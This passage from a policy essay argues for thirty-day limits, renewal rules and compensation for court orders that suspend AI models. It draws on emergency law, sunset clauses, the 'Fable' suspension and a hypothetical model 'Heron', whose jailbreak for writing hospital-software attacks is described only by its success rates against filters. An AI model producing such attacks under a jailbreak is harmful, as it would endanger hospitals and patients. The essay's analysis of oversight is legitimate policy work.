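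### Does renewal make the end date meaningless?

Critics of expiry dates can point to the National Emergencies Act, a 1976 law meant to stop presidential emergencies from running forever. An emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the ninety days before the anniversary, as a presidential message in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) explains. In practice presidents publish the notice, and the United States had forty-eight emergencies in force in August 2025, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis, which began in 1979 and ended in 1981.

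Renewal takes little effort. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and extended it a year later without further explanation.

The act relied on Congress to step in, and that hasn't worked either. Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency but has almost never done so. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, ending one has also required the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended. When opponents of Trump's tariffs tried to force votes in 2025, the House adopted rules that excluded whole months from the act's calendar-day deadlines, as the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* (2026) recounts.

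This is strong evidence against letting the official who wants an order renew it alone, but much weaker evidence against expiry dates themselves. In August 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that limits such control to thirty days unless Congress extends it. Congress didn't extend it, and the takeover ended on time, according to CBS News' *Federal takeover of D.C. police expiring today*. Trump wasn't publicly pushing for an extension by then, so this wasn't a hard test of the limit, but the takeover did end when continuing it required someone else's approval.

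The same episode shows how officials can try to get around a limit. Before the thirty days ran out, Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of the city's police if Congress did not act. Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that none of the 137 powers available in a national emergency covers them. Export controls would be a more realistic way around an AI order, because the government has already used them for that purpose.

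Research on sunset clauses, which end a law or agency on a set date unless legislators renew it, also suggests that temporary measures can actually expire. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws in a study of Israel's parliament expired, contrary to what scholars had assumed. Some may have expired because they had served their purpose, so the finding doesn't show that anyone reviewed them carefully.

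US states began adopting sunset laws for their agencies in the 1970s. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* uses about sixty years of state data and associates these laws with a 27 percent rise in economic output per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for the effect of a review procedure, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. The more useful finding is that the gains taper off after about five years. The institute attributes this to the first reviews eliminating the worst agencies and the rest learning how to survive. It recommends requiring an active vote for each renewal and making continuation harder.

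Law professor Jacob Gersen favors temporary legislation as the default in certain fields, but warns that it has "a potential political dark side". An AI order seems well suited to a time limit, because the facts change quickly and the first decision is made with little information.

Even requiring an active vote may not change many outcomes. The latest version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, announced in August, would end a national emergency after thirty days unless Congress approved it (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergencies under an earlier version, though there might be fewer of them or they might be shorter.

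A judge could fall into the same habit, particularly if each renewal brought the same witnesses and charts. To make that less likely, the government should have to rerun its tests before every renewal, on the current safeguards and against current rival models. The judge should also have to explain in writing why a narrower order wouldn't now be enough.

### The Atlantic Council's thirty days

The Atlantic Council essay on the Fable shutdown has the most specific proposal for an AI order. Before suspending public access to a model, the executive branch would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. It would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within forty-eight hours. The order would expire after thirty days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The essay borrows written findings and notice to Congress from the laws on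 sanctions and foreign investment.

The written finding would be useful because the developer could appeal it in court. Notice to Congress would be less useful, because Congress has received notices about national emergencies for decades and seldom acted on them. It would be even less likely to act within a month.

"New evidence" needs a clearer definition. If a model is still as dangerous as when it was suspended, the government may have nothing new to report, and a strict judge might lift the suspension for that reason. The better rule is to require current evidence, such as a new test, even if the result is the same, rather than let the government resubmit its first petition. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by basing each renewal of its ninety-day final orders on the facts at that time, though it leaves the decision to the commerce secretary.

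The repair of Fable suggests that thirty days is enough for a problem with safeguards. The government withdrew its order after eighteen days, which was long enough for Anthropic to try one repair that failed and another that passed. A two-week limit like the one for gun orders would have ended the order before the repair was ready. The FRONTIER Act's limit of forty-five days for a provisional order would have been far longer than needed.

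The cost of a thirty-day suspension to a developer is harder to estimate. FutureSearch's forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue rate for May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the suspension, mainly because the company's other models stayed online. But its forecasts showed more downside risk. The low end of its range for Anthropic's market value ninety days after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimated chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 percent. When the government lifted the order, the low end of the market value range recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic went public in November.

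These are one forecaster's estimates, not reported losses, but they suggest that a large developer can survive a month without its best model, though a small company with only one model might not.

An order with no known end date makes planning difficult. On June 18, FutureSearch's median date for Fable's return was July 22, and its 80 percent range ran to January 31, 2027. Under a thirty-day limit, Fable would have come back by July 12 unless the government had made its case again. Investors and customers could have planned around that date, even if they thought a renewal was possible.

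### Repeat orders and early release

An end date means little if the government can get a new interim order the next day. The FRONTIER Act requires materially different facts for a second provisional order, and an AI statute should keep that rule. The government could then seek a second order if a jailbreak defeated the repaired safeguards, but not if it had only a new intelligence report that officials were still worried about the original jailbreak. The rule should also cover export controls and any other federal power that could be used to take the model offline.

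The developer shouldn't have to wait for the order to expire if it finds a fix sooner. State rules for ending an order early vary widely, according to Giffords' comparison. Most states make respondents prove that they are no longer dangerous, and many allow only one request during the order. California and Vermont end the order unless there is still clear and convincing evidence of danger. Virginia makes respondents wait thirty days before asking for the order to end.

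Limiting the developer to one request for early release would suit software poorly, because a first repair often fails and the second one works. The developer should be able to ask whenever it has a new repair or new test results, and the judge should rule within three days. During the interim order, the government should have to answer the developer's evidence, because it hasn't yet proved its case. Once the judge has found the danger clearly proved, it is fair to require a developer seeking early release to show that its repair more likely than not works. At the next scheduled renewal, the burden of proof returns to the government.

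### Who pays for a mistaken order?

At present, the developer would almost certainly bear its own losses from a wrongful suspension. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure exempts the federal government from posting security, such as a bond, to cover those losses, and the Supreme Court said in *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759* (1983) that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction can't claim damages if nobody posted a bond. The FRONTIER Act's emergency-order section, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, doesn't provide for security or compensation.

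Other laws offer a developer little help in recovering its losses from a suspension. The Equal Access to Justice Act makes the government pay some winning parties' legal fees, but not those of a company worth more than $7 million. A developer could argue that the government had taken its property and owed compensation under the Fifth Amendment, but courts have been wary of that argument when a restriction is temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a thirty-two-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

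Rule 65(c) doesn't exempt states from posting a bond, which matters if state attorneys general can petition when the federal agency fails to act. A judge who demanded a $1 billion bond would make that power useless. Judges have some freedom to set the amount, but Congress should exempt a state that brings sworn evidence and has no commercial interest.

The case for compensation is mostly about fairness. Suppose one in six suspended models is dangerous, each dangerous one would have caused $20 billion of damage, and each mistaken suspension costs $1 billion. Six orders would then prevent $20 billion of damage and cost five companies that did nothing wrong a total of $5 billion. The public benefits, so it is reasonable to ask the public to share the cost.

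But an agency that had to find $5 billion in its own budget would stop asking for orders, including the one that would have prevented a disaster. As a compromise, the government could owe nothing for the first thirty days if it acted honestly. For any later period that a court finds unjustified, the Treasury would pay the developer's proven losses. Officials could then act quickly on uncertain evidence but would have reason to think hard before renewing. If they misled the court, the Treasury should pay from the first day.

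Customers would still bear some losses. The statute could require the developer to refund subscriptions for the days the model is offline, but nobody is likely to repay a business for contracts it lost in the meantime.

### A thirty-day schedule for an imaginary model

Suppose that a developer called Northlight sells a model called Heron. An outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets Heron to write working attacks on widely used hospital software. Government engineers repeat it successfully in 17 of 20 attempts. On each of three rival models, it works once in 20 attempts. The agency petitions a federal judge, and the case runs like this:

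| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The judge grants an interim order by telephone. Northlight must send all computer-security requests to an older model that did poorly on the same test. Both sides preserve their evidence, and the court schedules the hearing. |
| 2 | Northlight argues that the case could have waited. The judge disagrees, because the attacks work within minutes and hospitals haven't patched the software. |
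| 3 | The government hands over the jailbreak and its test records. Northlight gives the testers and the court's expert access to Heron. |
| 9 | Northlight submits a new filter and asks for early release. |
| 12 | The original jailbreak now fails in all 300 attempts, but variants written by another team succeed in 24 of 300. The judge keeps the order. |
| 19 | Northlight submits a second filter, which also locks an account after five blocked requests. |
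| 22 | One variant in 300 gets through, and the answer is missing the steps that make the attack work. |
| 24 | The two sides exchange full transcripts and their latest tests of rival models. |
| 26 | The judge holds the hearing. |
| 28 | The judge rules. |
| 30 | The order expires if the judge has neither renewed nor extended it. |

The first filter appeared to block the reported technique completely, but variants succeeded 8 percent of the time, which would give an attacker a 57 percent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. With the second filter, an attacker who loses the account after five attempts has less than a 2 percent chance of getting through, and any answer would probably be incomplete. A determined attacker could open more accounts, so the judge would also want to know how quickly Northlight can link them.

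At the hearing, the government clearly proves that Heron can write the attacks and is far better at this than its rivals, but not that outsiders can still get past the safeguards. The judge ends the order on day 28, and Northlight restores the full service that afternoon. The new filter blocks more harmless programming requests, which will annoy customers but is no reason to keep the order.

If the second filter had failed too, the judge could have renewed the order for up to thirty days, still limited to computer-security requests. The government would have had to test the safeguards again before asking for another renewal. If hospitals had patched the software by then, the government would also have had to show that Heron could find new ways in.
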